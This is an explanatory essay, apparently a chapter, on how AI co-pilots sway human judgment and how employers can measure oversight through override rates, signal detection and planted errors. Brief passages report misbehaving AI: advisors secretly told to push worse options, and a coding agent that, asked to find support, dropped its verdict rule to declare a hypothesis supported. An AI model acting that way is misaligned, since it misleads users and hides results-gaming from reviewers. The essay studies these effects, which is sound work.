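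Already having a view protected participants only a little. When the agent disagreed with the side they had taken, 60% switched. That was 53 points higher than when it agreed, which implies that only about 7% switched in that case. This is mildly discouraging for designs that make people record a judgment before they see the AI's. Experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), although a trial of 50 people would miss modest differences between such groups.

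### What the analysts said afterwards

Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices in writing, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

The last figure has attracted the most alarmed commentary, but it needs careful reading because the researchers had asked participants to justify their choices. A doctor justifying a prescription will normally cite the evidence for the drug, not the colleague who suggested it, and nobody would call that self-deception. Some of the analysts may have adopted the argument because they found it convincing, and others may have gone along with it to finish the job. Herdağdelen and colleagues do not claim to know which explanation is right.

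Some evidence suggests that people don't notice this kind of influence. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, recounts an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated asking prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the asking price influenced their valuations as much as it influenced those of undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had affected them, while the agents largely denied it.

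Either way, the trial undermines a common method of measuring reliance, which is to ask people how much they relied on the AI. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) concludes that their answers give an incomplete picture of how much it influenced them. A reviewer's signature has the same weakness if the organisation treats it as proof of an independent opinion.

### Influence is not the same as error

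Over-reliance means accepting wrong suggestions. None of the options in this trial was wrong, so the 86% figure does not measure over-reliance, and the trial has no catch rate. Following a knowledgeable assistant on a close call may be sensible, especially for participants who knew the statistics but were new to farming.

The agent may well have reduced ordinary mistakes. Another 11 analysts did the task without AI, and IT之家 reports serious flaws in method or code in 55% of their analyses, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. However, these 11 analysts had chosen to work without AI, so the two groups may have differed from the start, and 55% of 11 is only six people.

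Measuring error requires a task with a better and a worse answer. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes such an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people rated four options for everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after talking to an AI advisor. The researchers had designed one option to be the best and had secretly instructed some advisors to promote a worse one. Those advisors raised the odds of preferring the worse option by roughly five to eight times, and in the financial scenarios at least 78% of the people who used them still called them helpful. The experiment shows people following bad advice, but these advisors were instructed to mislead, while the agent in Anthropic's trial was instructed to be honest. The experiment's error rate therefore can't be used in place of the one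 missing from Anthropic's trial.

Several features of Anthropic's trial limit what we can conclude from it. The researchers instructed the agent to take a side, which probably made it more one-sided than a normal assistant. They used a single task with invented data, and registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Every participant's agent had a leaning, so the trial compares the two leanings but does not compare unrequested advice with advice on request.

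The objection about the deliberate leaning is weaker than it looks, because the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs when the researchers didn't assign it a side. An ordinary agent apparently has leanings on this task too, and they are the same for everyone who uses it. One analyst who defers on a close call loses very little, but if a hundred analysts defer to the same agent, what looks like a hundred independent judgments may be closer to one.

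Evidence from another task complicates that worry. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, each run the same study 20 times to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Seventy-three human teams had already analysed the same data. Neither agent settled on one standard analysis. Codex varied its methods about as much as the human teams, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models per run as Codex.

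The two findings are compatible. Claude Code fitted an average of 50 models per run, so it could explore widely. The cooperative's analysts had to commit to one option at each step, and an agent that can use many methods may still choose one of them most often.

Alizadeh and colleagues also told Claude Code to look for results supporting the hypothesis. The share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, while the numerical estimates hardly changed. The agent had dropped the rule for turning estimates into a verdict, so a reviewer who checked every number could easily miss the problem.

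### On by default or on request

The best argument for default-on is that people don't know when they need help. A clinician who wrongly believes a repeat test can wait has no reason to ask for a second opinion, and a programmer won't request a fix for a bug she hasn't seen. Suggestions that come only on request go mainly to people who already have doubts. Default-on also saves users the work of asking, which adds up over hundreds of small suggestions a day.

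Asking first lets people form their own view before they see the agent's. An analyst who has already thought about how to define productivity can use the agent's answer as a second view. Anthropic's researchers suggest that the agent can help by asking for the analyst's opinion or arguing both sides. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026), based on interviews with 17 scientists, also argues that scientists who hand over a data analysis need to know which methods the agent used, because they remain responsible for those methods.

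In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026), 20 professionals took a data-science hiring test with the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often chose to check the agent's work and accept a less complete result. Participants decided how much to delegate, so the invalid solutions may partly reflect who chose to delegate heavily rather than the effect of delegating.

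For tasks with right answers, the choice depends on quantities that an employer can measure. Let *u* be the share of cases that people get wrong unaided, *w* the share of suggestions that are wrong, and *c* the catch rate. Assume for simplicity that people accept the correct suggestions and properly fix the wrong ones they catch. Showing a suggestion every time then leaves errors in *w*(1 − *c*) of cases, and it beats working alone if

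*w*(1 − *c*) < *u*.

If the AI is wrong less often than the unaided person, showing suggestions by default reduces errors even when the person catches none of the AI's mistakes. If the AI is wrong in 15% of cases and the unaided person in 10%, the person has to catch more than a third of the AI's mistakes for default-on suggestions to reduce errors.

When suggestions appear only on request, people see fewer of them and may check them better. Whether this reduces errors can depend on how often people make mistakes unaided. Suppose the AI is wrong 15% of the time and people catch 20% of its errors when suggestions always appear. That leaves 12 errors per 100 cases. Now suppose suggestions appear only on request, and people ask for them in 30 of the 100 cases and catch 60% of the AI's errors there. That leaves 1.8 errors in those 30 cases. If people get 10% of the other 70 wrong, the total is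 8.8 errors, and on-request is better. If they get 20% wrong, the total is 15.8, and default-on is better.

These numbers are invented. To get real ones, an employer would randomly assign people to work without suggestions, with suggestions on request, or with suggestions shown every time, then score the finished work against independently established answers. Comparing acceptance rates would be misleading, because people who ask for a suggestion already want one and will probably accept more of what they get.

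Close calls need a different test because there are no errors to count. An employer could use a coin flip, as in Anthropic's trial, to assign the agent's leaning under both arrangements and see whether the 72-point gap shrinks when the agent waits for a request. Whether a smaller gap is worth the extra effort depends on the work's purpose. A team choosing between two equally good naming styles may be glad to let the agent decide. A board that commissions a second analysis to check the first is paying for a separate judgment, and it gets very little for its money if the same agent's preferences decided both.

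## Why people stop checking a system that is usually right

An analyst loses little by deferring to an agent on a close call, but people also let through obvious mistakes that they know how to spot. Psychologists have studied this in experiments, often using flight simulators, and found several causes that tend to work together.

### Attention goes to other work

The simplest cause is that the reviewer is busy. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some people, the share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed low or stayed high throughout. For others, it switched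 between low and high every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people whose automation stayed equally reliable throughout were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was.

Some of the unchanging automation was consistently poor, so being usually right isn't the whole explanation, and predictability seems to matter too. A later version of the experiment moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, but this did not solve the problem, which suggests people weren't missing failures just because the display was off to one side.

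*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* similarly concludes from the wider literature that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. This is a problem for co-pilots, because an employer that buys one to save time may well fill that time with other work. A doctor who saves an hour a day by using a co-pilot's drafts may be given another hour of patients, and then has more to think about while she reads the drafts.

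People can do worse with an imperfect aid than with no aid. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. According to Aviation Today (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer while the rest had only the instruments. The researchers told both groups that the instruments were 100% reliable. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the group without it did better.

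People with the computer made errors of both omission and commission. Divided attention explains the omissions fairly well, because people with the computer can wait for an alert instead of constantly scanning the instruments, as people without it must. The errors of commission are harder to explain, since people could have caught the bad advice by checking an instrument that everyone believed to be correct.

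The students may not have looked at the reading, or they may have seen it and discounted it. They may also have looked straight at it without taking it in, as people can do with contradictory information. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* gives attention the central role in both complacency and automation bias, which makes the two harder to separate in practice than in the example of the two doctors and the abnormal blood test.

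### A run of correct suggestions

People check where they expect errors, and a run of correct suggestions gives them good reason to expect fewer. If someone starts with no idea of a system's error rate and then sees *n* correct suggestions in a row, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule in probability, puts the chance that the next one is wrong at 1/(*n* + 2). That chance is 10% after 8 correct suggestions and 1% after 98.

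The rule assumes that the person would have noticed an error. In practice, a reviewer counts every error she misses as a correct draft, so

error rate she sees = true error rate × catch rate.

If 10% of an AI co-pilot's drafts are wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of those, she sees errors in 8% of drafts. If she gets busy and her catch rate falls to 20%, she sees errors in only 2%. The system then appears to have improved, which gives her a reason to check even less.

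People don't always need a long run of successes before they stop checking. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, describes a near miss involving a British railway crew near Doncaster in 2015. The crew had walked back from their work site without incident earlier that day while trains were still running, so they assumed it would be fine to do the same after lunch.

People's expectations of a system can also change without any experience of it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had people classify samples of dark and light cells with help from an AI. They told one group that the AI was 80% correct and another that it was 20% wrong, which means the same thing, and told a third group nothing. In the first phase of one experiment, when the AI gave bad advice, the group told nothing misclassified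 29% of the samples, compared with 20% for the "80% correct" group and 13% for the "20% wrong" group. The wording made no apparent difference when the AI was right. Since everyone used the same AI, expecting fewer errors seems to make people more likely to accept them.

### When experience does not correct the belief

Two experiments with a total of 223 physicians suggest that seeing the results often doesn't correct people who trust a system too much because they misjudge its error rate. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked each physician to treat 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as "lowly sensitive". Physicians saw each patient's label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

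The labels had no relation to how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, averaging 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

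The physicians' own decisions helped make the labels look right. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, because more of the first group got the drug. A physician who compared total recoveries would see a real difference and could easily credit the AI with predicting it. To find the mistake, she had to compare the two groups' recovery rates among only the patients who had received the drug.

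The second experiment ruled out this explanation. Another 118 physicians could give patients a drug that had no effect, as 70% recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the "lowly sensitive" ones. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct answer was zero for both groups. The average physician left about 19 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover.

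The ratings for the "highly sensitive" patients are close to 70 in both experiments, the same as the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have judged the drug by how often people got better after taking it, without considering how many would have got better on their own. That would explain why they thought a useless drug worked, but not why they thought it worked better for one group.

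Some of this behaviour is defensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI had passed any tests, so they may have assumed that it had. Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to it could have been a sensible response to uncertainty. Each physician's evidence was also fairly noisy. With so few treated patients in each group, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 14 percentage points between the groups' recovery rates, so someone who began with strong trust in the labels had no decisive reason to stop trusting them. The defence is much weaker for the useless drug, because the ratings were far from what the patients' recoveries showed.

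The experiments used an online panel whose members reported their own profession, and real doctors usually know much more about a patient than a label. Still, the physicians in the experiments saw every outcome immediately, whereas a doctor who sends a drafted reply may never learn what happened to the patient.

### Rare errors and fluent ones

Even an attentive reviewer finds rare errors harder to catch, because most of what looks wrong turns out to be fine. Suppose 60% of wrong drafts and 5% of correct ones seem slightly odd to a doctor. If 10% of drafts are wrong, then out of 1,000 drafts, 60 wrong ones and 45 correct ones will seem odd. An odd-looking draft is more likely to be wrong than right, so it is worth investigating. If only 1% of drafts are wrong, 6 wrong ones and about 50 correct ones will seem odd, so nearly nine in ten odd-looking drafts are fine. Like the nurse with the false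 alarms, the doctor learns to ignore the feeling and sends out the 6 wrong drafts with the rest.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, found that as automation became more reliable, people trusted it more and monitored it less well. Monitoring also got worse as people gained experience with the system. Higher reliability makes errors rarer and leads people to expect fewer of them, and both will happen when a hospital upgrades its drafting system. This result can't separate the two causes of poorer monitoring.

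If people check a system less carefully as it improves, part of the benefit can disappear. If 10% of drafts are wrong and doctors catch 80% of those, 2% of drafts go out wrong. If a new version cuts the error rate to 1% but the catch rate falls to 20%, 0.8% go out wrong. That is 90% fewer wrong drafts but only 60% fewer wrong replies. If the new version cut the error rate only to 4% and the catch rate still fell to 20%, 3.2% of drafts would go out wrong, which is more than before the upgrade.

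Language models add a problem that the flight simulators mostly lacked, because a failing engine shows on a gauge, but a language model can write a wrong answer in the same confident prose as a right one. Suppose that only 10% of wrong drafts in the example above seemed odd to the doctor, instead of 60%. Even at a 10% error rate, more than four in five odd-looking drafts would then be correct, so the doctor's suspicion would hardly be worth acting on.

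Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment by Orson Xu and colleagues in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI dermatology tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. The explanations could persuade people even when the diagnosis was wrong, although the effect was much weaker among those with clinical training.

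A supporting source can make people more likely to accept a model's answer, even when the answer is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who had been wrong adopted the model's correct advice 77% of the time when it cited a supporting source, compared with 34% when it didn't. Physicians who had been right resisted its wrong advice 35% of the time when it cited a supporting source, compared with 92% when it didn't.

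A citation therefore raises the rate of good decisions by 43 points when the model is right and the physician is wrong, and lowers it by 57 points when the reverse is true. On those figures, citations improve overall accuracy if the first kind of case is at least 1.33 times as common as the second, a ratio a good model should easily reach. The answers with supporting sources may also have been more convincing in other ways, so the citations may not fully explain either change.

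Participants rated whether each source supported the model's answer, so they had apparently paid the sources at least some attention. Careful reviewers usually open citations, but here doing so was associated with accepting more wrong answers. The sources may have made it harder to tell good advice from bad by giving both the same kind of support.

### Experts and training

Many organisations respond to these problems by teaching staff about AI's weaknesses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., *NEJM AI*, 2026) describes a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had already completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and conventional sources as they wished.

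Half the doctors could see ChatGPT's unaltered, error-free advice. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately added errors to the advice for three of the six cases. The errors were subtle, but *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the trial's registration on MedPath, indicates that trained doctors should have been able to spot them. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which calls the danger a "fluency trap".

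Three physicians graded the reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

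These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because the advice in three of the six cases was sound. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the 14-point gap in first-choice diagnoses would have been about 29 points on the other three.

The scores alone can't show whether the doctors failed to check the advice or checked it and deferred anyway. Every doctor had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped. It also can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none, because no group worked without ChatGPT. But the training and the freedom to ignore the AI were not enough to prevent flawed advice from having a large effect.

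This was predictable from older research. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training or instructions do not prevent automation bias, which also affects decisions made by teams. A warning can still reduce errors, though. The group that Vicente and Matute told about a 20% error rate still accepted some bad advice, but made fewer than half as many errors on the samples with bad advice as the group they told nothing.

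Knowledge of the subject may help more than knowledge of AI. In the dermatology experiment, clinical training sharply reduced the influence of the explanations, which supports this. Someone with training can notice that a well-written diagnosis is wrong, while a general warning about hallucinations doesn't show which sentence is false.

### When a check is worth its cost

None of this means that people should check everything. A check takes time, and on average it pays only if

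error rate × catch rate × loss > cost of the check.

A check is worth doing if it saves more time than it takes. Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and catches 80% of errors, unchecked errors always get through, and each error that gets through takes 100 minutes to fix. If 10% of suggestions are wrong, a check saves an average of 0.10 × 0.80 × 100 = 8 minutes, so it is worth doing. At an error rate of 1%, it saves only 0.8 minutes, which is less than the 5 minutes it takes. The break-even error rate is 5/(0.80 × 100), or 6.25%.

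A quick look may still be worthwhile below that rate. If a 12-second glance catches 30% of errors, then at a 1% error rate it saves an average of 0.3 minutes per suggestion and takes 0.2. In that case, the best approach is to glance at every suggestion and fully check only the few that the glance gives reason to doubt.

Moray and Inagaki used this kind of reasoning in 2000 to object to the idea of complacency as researchers had been measuring it. Low checking is complacent only if it is below the optimal amount. Someone who skips the 5-minute check when 1% of suggestions are wrong is doing the right thing, but will still let errors through. A missed error is therefore not enough to show complacency. A researcher has to work out how often an ideal reviewer would have checked and show that the person checked less. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they warned against blaming the operator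 for behaviour that "may rather be the fault of poor systems design."

The objection is a strong one against the 1993 experiment, which inferred complacency from missed failures. People with three tasks have to neglect each of them some of the time, so even the best possible division of attention will miss something. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to supply the missing standard by measuring how efficiently people divided their attention in a similar simulation. When the model was applied to existing data, people with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently. However, they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency.

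In that model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. This seems to contradict the formula, in which a lower error rate makes checking less worthwhile. Both can hold if a check takes so little effort that it is worthwhile at every error rate in the experiment, as a look at a gauge might be. Reading a patient's chart takes much more effort, so the best amount of checking is more likely to depend on how good the drafts are.

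The objection is weaker against the other classic experiment, because students who followed the computer's advice when it contradicted instruments they knew to be reliable would have saved very little effort by not looking. It is also a weak defense of the physicians' ratings of the useless drug, because the recoveries appeared on the screen whether or not the physicians wanted to check them.

To decide how much to check, a reviewer also needs the true error rate, which she may not know. The doctor who catches only 20% of errors because she is busy, for example, sees errors in 2% of drafts when the true rate is 10%. She calculates that a proper 5-minute check would save 0.02 × 0.80 × 100 = 1.6 minutes, so she skips it. At the true rate, the check would save 8 minutes, so she is checking too little even though her reasoning is sound.

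For the same reason, occasional checks can be worth more than the formula suggests. Someone who stopped checking because only 1% of drafts were wrong will not easily find out that a software update has raised the error rate to 10%.

By the same formula, checking can also take more time than it saves when errors are hard to spot. If 10% of suggestions are wrong but a check catches only a tenth of those, it saves an average of 0.10 × 0.10 × 100 = 1 minute and takes 5. The reviewer is right to skip the check, even though one suggestion in ten is still wrong. This is the "impossible task" that Bainbridge described, and asking the reviewer to try harder won't fix it.

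### When someone else bears the loss

In these examples, the person who spends the 5 minutes also saves the 100. That may be roughly true of a programmer fixing her own code, but a patient bears most of the loss from a wrong medical reply. If the reviewer feels only a share *s* of the loss, whether through conscience, reputation or the risk of a complaint, then checking is worth it to her only if

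error rate × catch rate × *s* × loss > cost of the check.

With a 10% error rate and *s* = 0.1, a check that prevents harm equivalent to 8 minutes is worth only 0.8 minutes to the reviewer. Her break-even error rate rises from 6.25% to 62.5%, so she would skip the check even if half the drafts were wrong.

Safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones, as reported by Aerossurance, suggests replacing the label "complacency" with two questions: whether the person perceived the risk, and whether they were willing to tolerate it. The busy doctor who thinks 2% of drafts are wrong when the figure is 10% has misperceived the risk. A doctor who knows the figure and sends the drafts unread is tolerating a risk that falls mostly on patients. Better information about errors could change the first doctor's behaviour but would not change the second's.

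Both doctors are complacent by the definition used here, because how much they should check depends partly on what is at stake for the patient. The second doctor may be acting rationally from her own point of view, but she is still checking too little.

Most doctors care a great deal about their patients, so their *s* may be close to 1, but they may still skip the check when they are short of time. If a doctor is already running late, 5 minutes of checking may delay her next patient or keep her at work into the evening, and she may reasonably count that as a loss of 10. At a 10% error rate, that is more than the 8 the check saves, even if she gives the patient's loss its full weight.

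Making reviewers bear more of the loss from an error can also lead them to check too much. Suppose a doctor fears for her licence and treats an error as ten times as bad as it is for everyone combined. At a 1% error rate, a check seems to her to be worth 8 minutes, although it really saves 0.8. She therefore spends 5 minutes checking every draft, and the co-pilot may no longer save her any time.

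An employer can have the same incentive to skip checks as an indifferent reviewer. A hospital that sets quotas too high for its doctors to read the drafts properly saves 5 minutes on every skipped check, while its patients bear most of the harm from missed errors.

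## How to read acceptance and override rates

Employers usually look first at the override rate to see whether staff still check an AI co-pilot's suggestions. This is the share of suggestions that people reject or change in substance. It is easy to calculate but hard to interpret, because it counts both the wrong suggestions people caught and the correct ones they needlessly rejected.

Let *e* be the share of suggestions that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate (the share of correct suggestions that people override). The override rate *O* is then

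*O* = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

If people either accept or override every suggestion, the acceptance rate is 1 − *O*, so it has the same problem.

### Two teams with the same override rate

Suppose two teams each override 7% of suggestions. The first team's co-pilot is wrong 5% of the time, and the team catches 90% of the errors and overrides 2.63% of the correct suggestions. The second team's co-pilot is wrong 20% of the time, and the team catches only 20% of the errors and overrides 3.75% of the correct suggestions.

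| Out of 1,000 suggestions | Team one | Team two |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and overridden | 45 | 40 |
| Wrong and accepted | 5 | 160 |
| Correct and overridden | 25 | 30 |
| Correct and accepted | 925 | 770 |

Each team overrides 70 suggestions and accepts 930. About 0.5% of the suggestions team one accepts are wrong, compared with 17% for team two, but a manager who sees only the override rate can't tell the two teams apart.

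An override rate of 7% is compatible with any error rate. The team could be needlessly rejecting 7% of the suggestions from a co-pilot that is always right, or catching only 7% of the errors from one that is always wrong.

It is therefore risky to treat overrides as a sign of health. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nkoom (2026) proposes a way to evaluate AI tools for finding a home and expects "meaningful overrides" from a healthy product, particularly among experienced buyers. Nkoom also recommends comparing acceptance with how well the homes later suited their buyers, which is much more informative. Reviewers could easily meet a target for overrides alone without catching any errors. Team two could double its override rate to 14% by rejecting another 70 correct suggestions and still let the same 160 errors through.

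### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, describes how well people detect what they are looking for. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who have to spot an AI's inaccurate or unfair outputs.

In this model, suggestions vary in how suspicious they look to the reviewer. Wrong suggestions look more suspicious on average, but some look fine, and some correct ones look suspicious. The reviewer overrides a suggestion when its suspiciousness passes a certain threshold.

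Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures how well the reviewer can tell wrong suggestions from correct ones. It is the distance between the average suspicion that each kind arouses, in standard deviations:

*d′* = Z(*c*) − Z(*f*).

Z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, 90% of the curve lies below 1.28, so Z(90%) is 1.28. Team one's sensitivity is 1.28 − (−1.94), or about 3.2, and team two's is −0.84 − (−1.78), or about 0.9. A reviewer who overrode wrong and correct suggestions equally often would score zero.

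The threshold is −½[Z(*c*) + Z(*f*)], which is 0.3 for team one and 1.3 for team two. Team two is therefore worse at spotting errors and also needs more evidence before it overrides a suggestion. Telling it to be more suspicious would lower its threshold but not change its sensitivity. To catch 90% of errors at its present sensitivity, team two would also have to override 63% of the correct suggestions.

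How suspicious a reviewer should be depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. Peh and colleagues give a formula for the best threshold. In simplified form, a reviewer should override a suggestion if

L > (1 − *e*)/*e* × (cost of a false override)/(cost of a missed error),

where L is how many times more often wrong suggestions look this suspicious than correct ones do. Team one overrides when L is above about 2.9, which is the best choice if a missed error costs 6.6 times as much as a false override. Team two overrides when L is above about 3.4. Because its co-pilot is wrong more often, that is the best choice only if a missed error costs 1.2 times as much as a false override. If a false override means a few minutes of retyping and a missed error could harm a patient, team two is far too reluctant to override.

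A skilled reviewer can have low measured sensitivity if she leaves many drafts unread. Suppose someone with team one's abilities reads only 22% of the drafts and accepts the rest unread. Her catch rate falls to 20% and her false override rate to 0.6%, so her measured sensitivity falls from 3.2 to 1.7, even though she judges the drafts she reads as well as before. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists poor attention, motivation and training among the reasons a reviewer can miss signs of a problem. These call for different remedies but produce similar acceptance and override rates.

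*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows why accuracy alone can also be misleading. In its experiment, 290 people judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, some got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others got tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation. The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or sensitivity. However, people who got recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, which makes a person more likely to accept a false theme and less likely to miss a real one.

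People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their thresholds were no different. The participants were members of the public who each judged only 20 sets, so the experiment could have missed modest differences in accuracy. If the same shift happened among analysts trying to identify suspects, more innocent people could face accusations while the analysts' overall accuracy stayed the same.

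### Planted errors and blind re-review

An employer knows *O* from its logs and has to find the other three quantities. It can measure the catch rate by planting known errors among the real suggestions. For a programming agent, a planted error might be a dangerous command that the agent asks permission to run.

The employer can estimate the false override rate with a blind re-review. An experienced colleague checks a random sample of real suggestions without knowing which ones the original reviewer overrode. Among those the colleague judges correct, the share that the original reviewer overrode is *f*. The error rate then follows from rearranging the formula for *O*, with the planted errors left out of the count:

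*e* = (*O* − *f*)/(*c* − *f*).

For team two, this gives (7 − 3.75)/(20 − 3.75), or 20%. The share of accepted suggestions that are wrong is *e*(1 − *c*)/(1 − *O*), or 17%.

The employer could estimate all three quantities from the colleague's judgments without planting errors, but real errors may be too rare. If 5% of suggestions are wrong, the colleague has to check about 1,000 to find 50 errors, whereas the employer can plant 50 in an afternoon.

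The colleague also has to be good at finding errors. If she misses half of team two's errors, she will count those drafts as correct, and the formula will give an error rate of 10% instead of 20%. She therefore needs more time than the original reviewer had, and access to the information needed to check each draft, such as the patient's full chart.

Small samples cause trouble too. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%, and the usual 95% margin of error is

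1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/50) = 0.13,

or 13 percentage points either way. A fall from 70% to 60% between two such tests could easily be chance. Halving the margin takes four times as many planted errors.

Results for one person are even less certain. A reviewer who catches all ten planted errors could still be missing up to 26% of such errors, by the exact 95% bound that Peh and colleagues use for a similar problem. She would have to catch 29 out of 29 to show that she misses fewer than 10%.

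A small error in the measured catch rate can cause a large error in the estimated error rate. Suppose each of the two teams gets 50 planted errors and catches exactly the expected number. Team one's catch rate would be 90%, give or take 8 points, which puts its co-pilot's error rate between 4.6% and 5.5%. Team two's catch rate would be 20%, give or take 11 points, which puts its co-pilot's error rate anywhere from 12% to about 60%. The estimate is less precise for team two because its catch rate is so close to its false override rate that its overrides carry little information about which suggestions are wrong.

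### What airports have learned

Airport security provides a precedent for testing reviewers with planted errors. The US Transportation Security Administration's page *Threat Image Projection* describes software that adds images of guns and explosives to X-ray images of real carry-on bags and displays a message when a screener misses one. The agency uses the results to assess individual screeners and plan their training.

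A co-pilot would need a similar safeguard. If a clinician accepts a draft with a planted error, the software has to stop that draft before it reaches the patient.

Screeners miss more threats when threats are rare. Frequent projected images help counter this and give screeners feedback they almost never get from real bags. This is good for safety, but it means the measured catch rate may be higher than it would be without the projected images. Similarly, if an employer plants errors for one month and then stops, reviewers may become less alert.

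Realism is the main weakness of projected threat images. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000), a US aviation agency report, set out a test of whether projected threats were as realistic as actual ones, which included comparing how well screeners did on each. Later research found that projected images can measure an individual's performance reliably if they are hard enough and each screener sees about 100 of them.

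Record-keeping has also been a problem. According to GAO (2016), the US government's audit office, the projected images are one of several ways the agency measures performance, alongside annual reviews and covert tests by people carrying prohibited items. But GAO also found that airports were not submitting the image results to the national database as the agency required, because software was incompatible and results did not upload automatically.

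Making realistic errors in text takes some care. For a commercial workplace test they are developing, Peh and colleagues asked a language model to state falsehoods about the candidate's materials, but it refused all five times. They now use code to insert errors after the model has written its draft. They copy types of error common in machine-written summaries, such as adding a claim the source doesn't support or leaving out something relevant. They also include true statements that sound surprising, so that a candidate can't do well by rejecting everything that looks odd.

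If planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the results will be too reassuring. Suppose team two catches 50% of planted errors but only 20% of real ones. The formula would then put the co-pilot's error rate at 7% instead of 20%, and the team would appear to accept wrong suggestions about 4% of the time instead of 17%. Reusing real past mistakes makes the test more realistic, but the employer can only reuse mistakes that somebody noticed.

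Organisations also have to repeat the test. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, note that such studies take expertise and money, and that it is unclear how often an organisation should rerun them after software updates or staff changes. They suggest starting with a checklist and running a study when the checklist results are unclear. That would save money, although team two could pass a checklist that covered only its training and its power to reject suggestions.

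All of this assumes that someone can determine which suggestions are wrong. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that many real decisions have no clear right answer because the goals and options are uncertain. *e* and *c* have no clear meaning for such decisions, or for the choices that the farming cooperative's analysts faced.

### How other measures mislead

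Planting errors takes effort, so most organisations rely on whatever their software already records.

The rate of **accepts per suggestion shown** depends heavily on which suggestions people see and how the software counts those they ignore. A display filter can raise this rate without improving the suggestions.

**Text that survives.** This measure misses errors that nobody notices. It is also nearly useless for messages to patients, because nobody can edit a message after it is sent.

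**Edit distance** is the number of characters you would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final version. It treats all characters alike. Changing "you can stop the tablets" to "you cannot stop the tablets" adds three characters and reverses the advice, while a friendly opening paragraph may add 200 characters and correct nothing. Someone has to read the edits to know which ones changed the substance.

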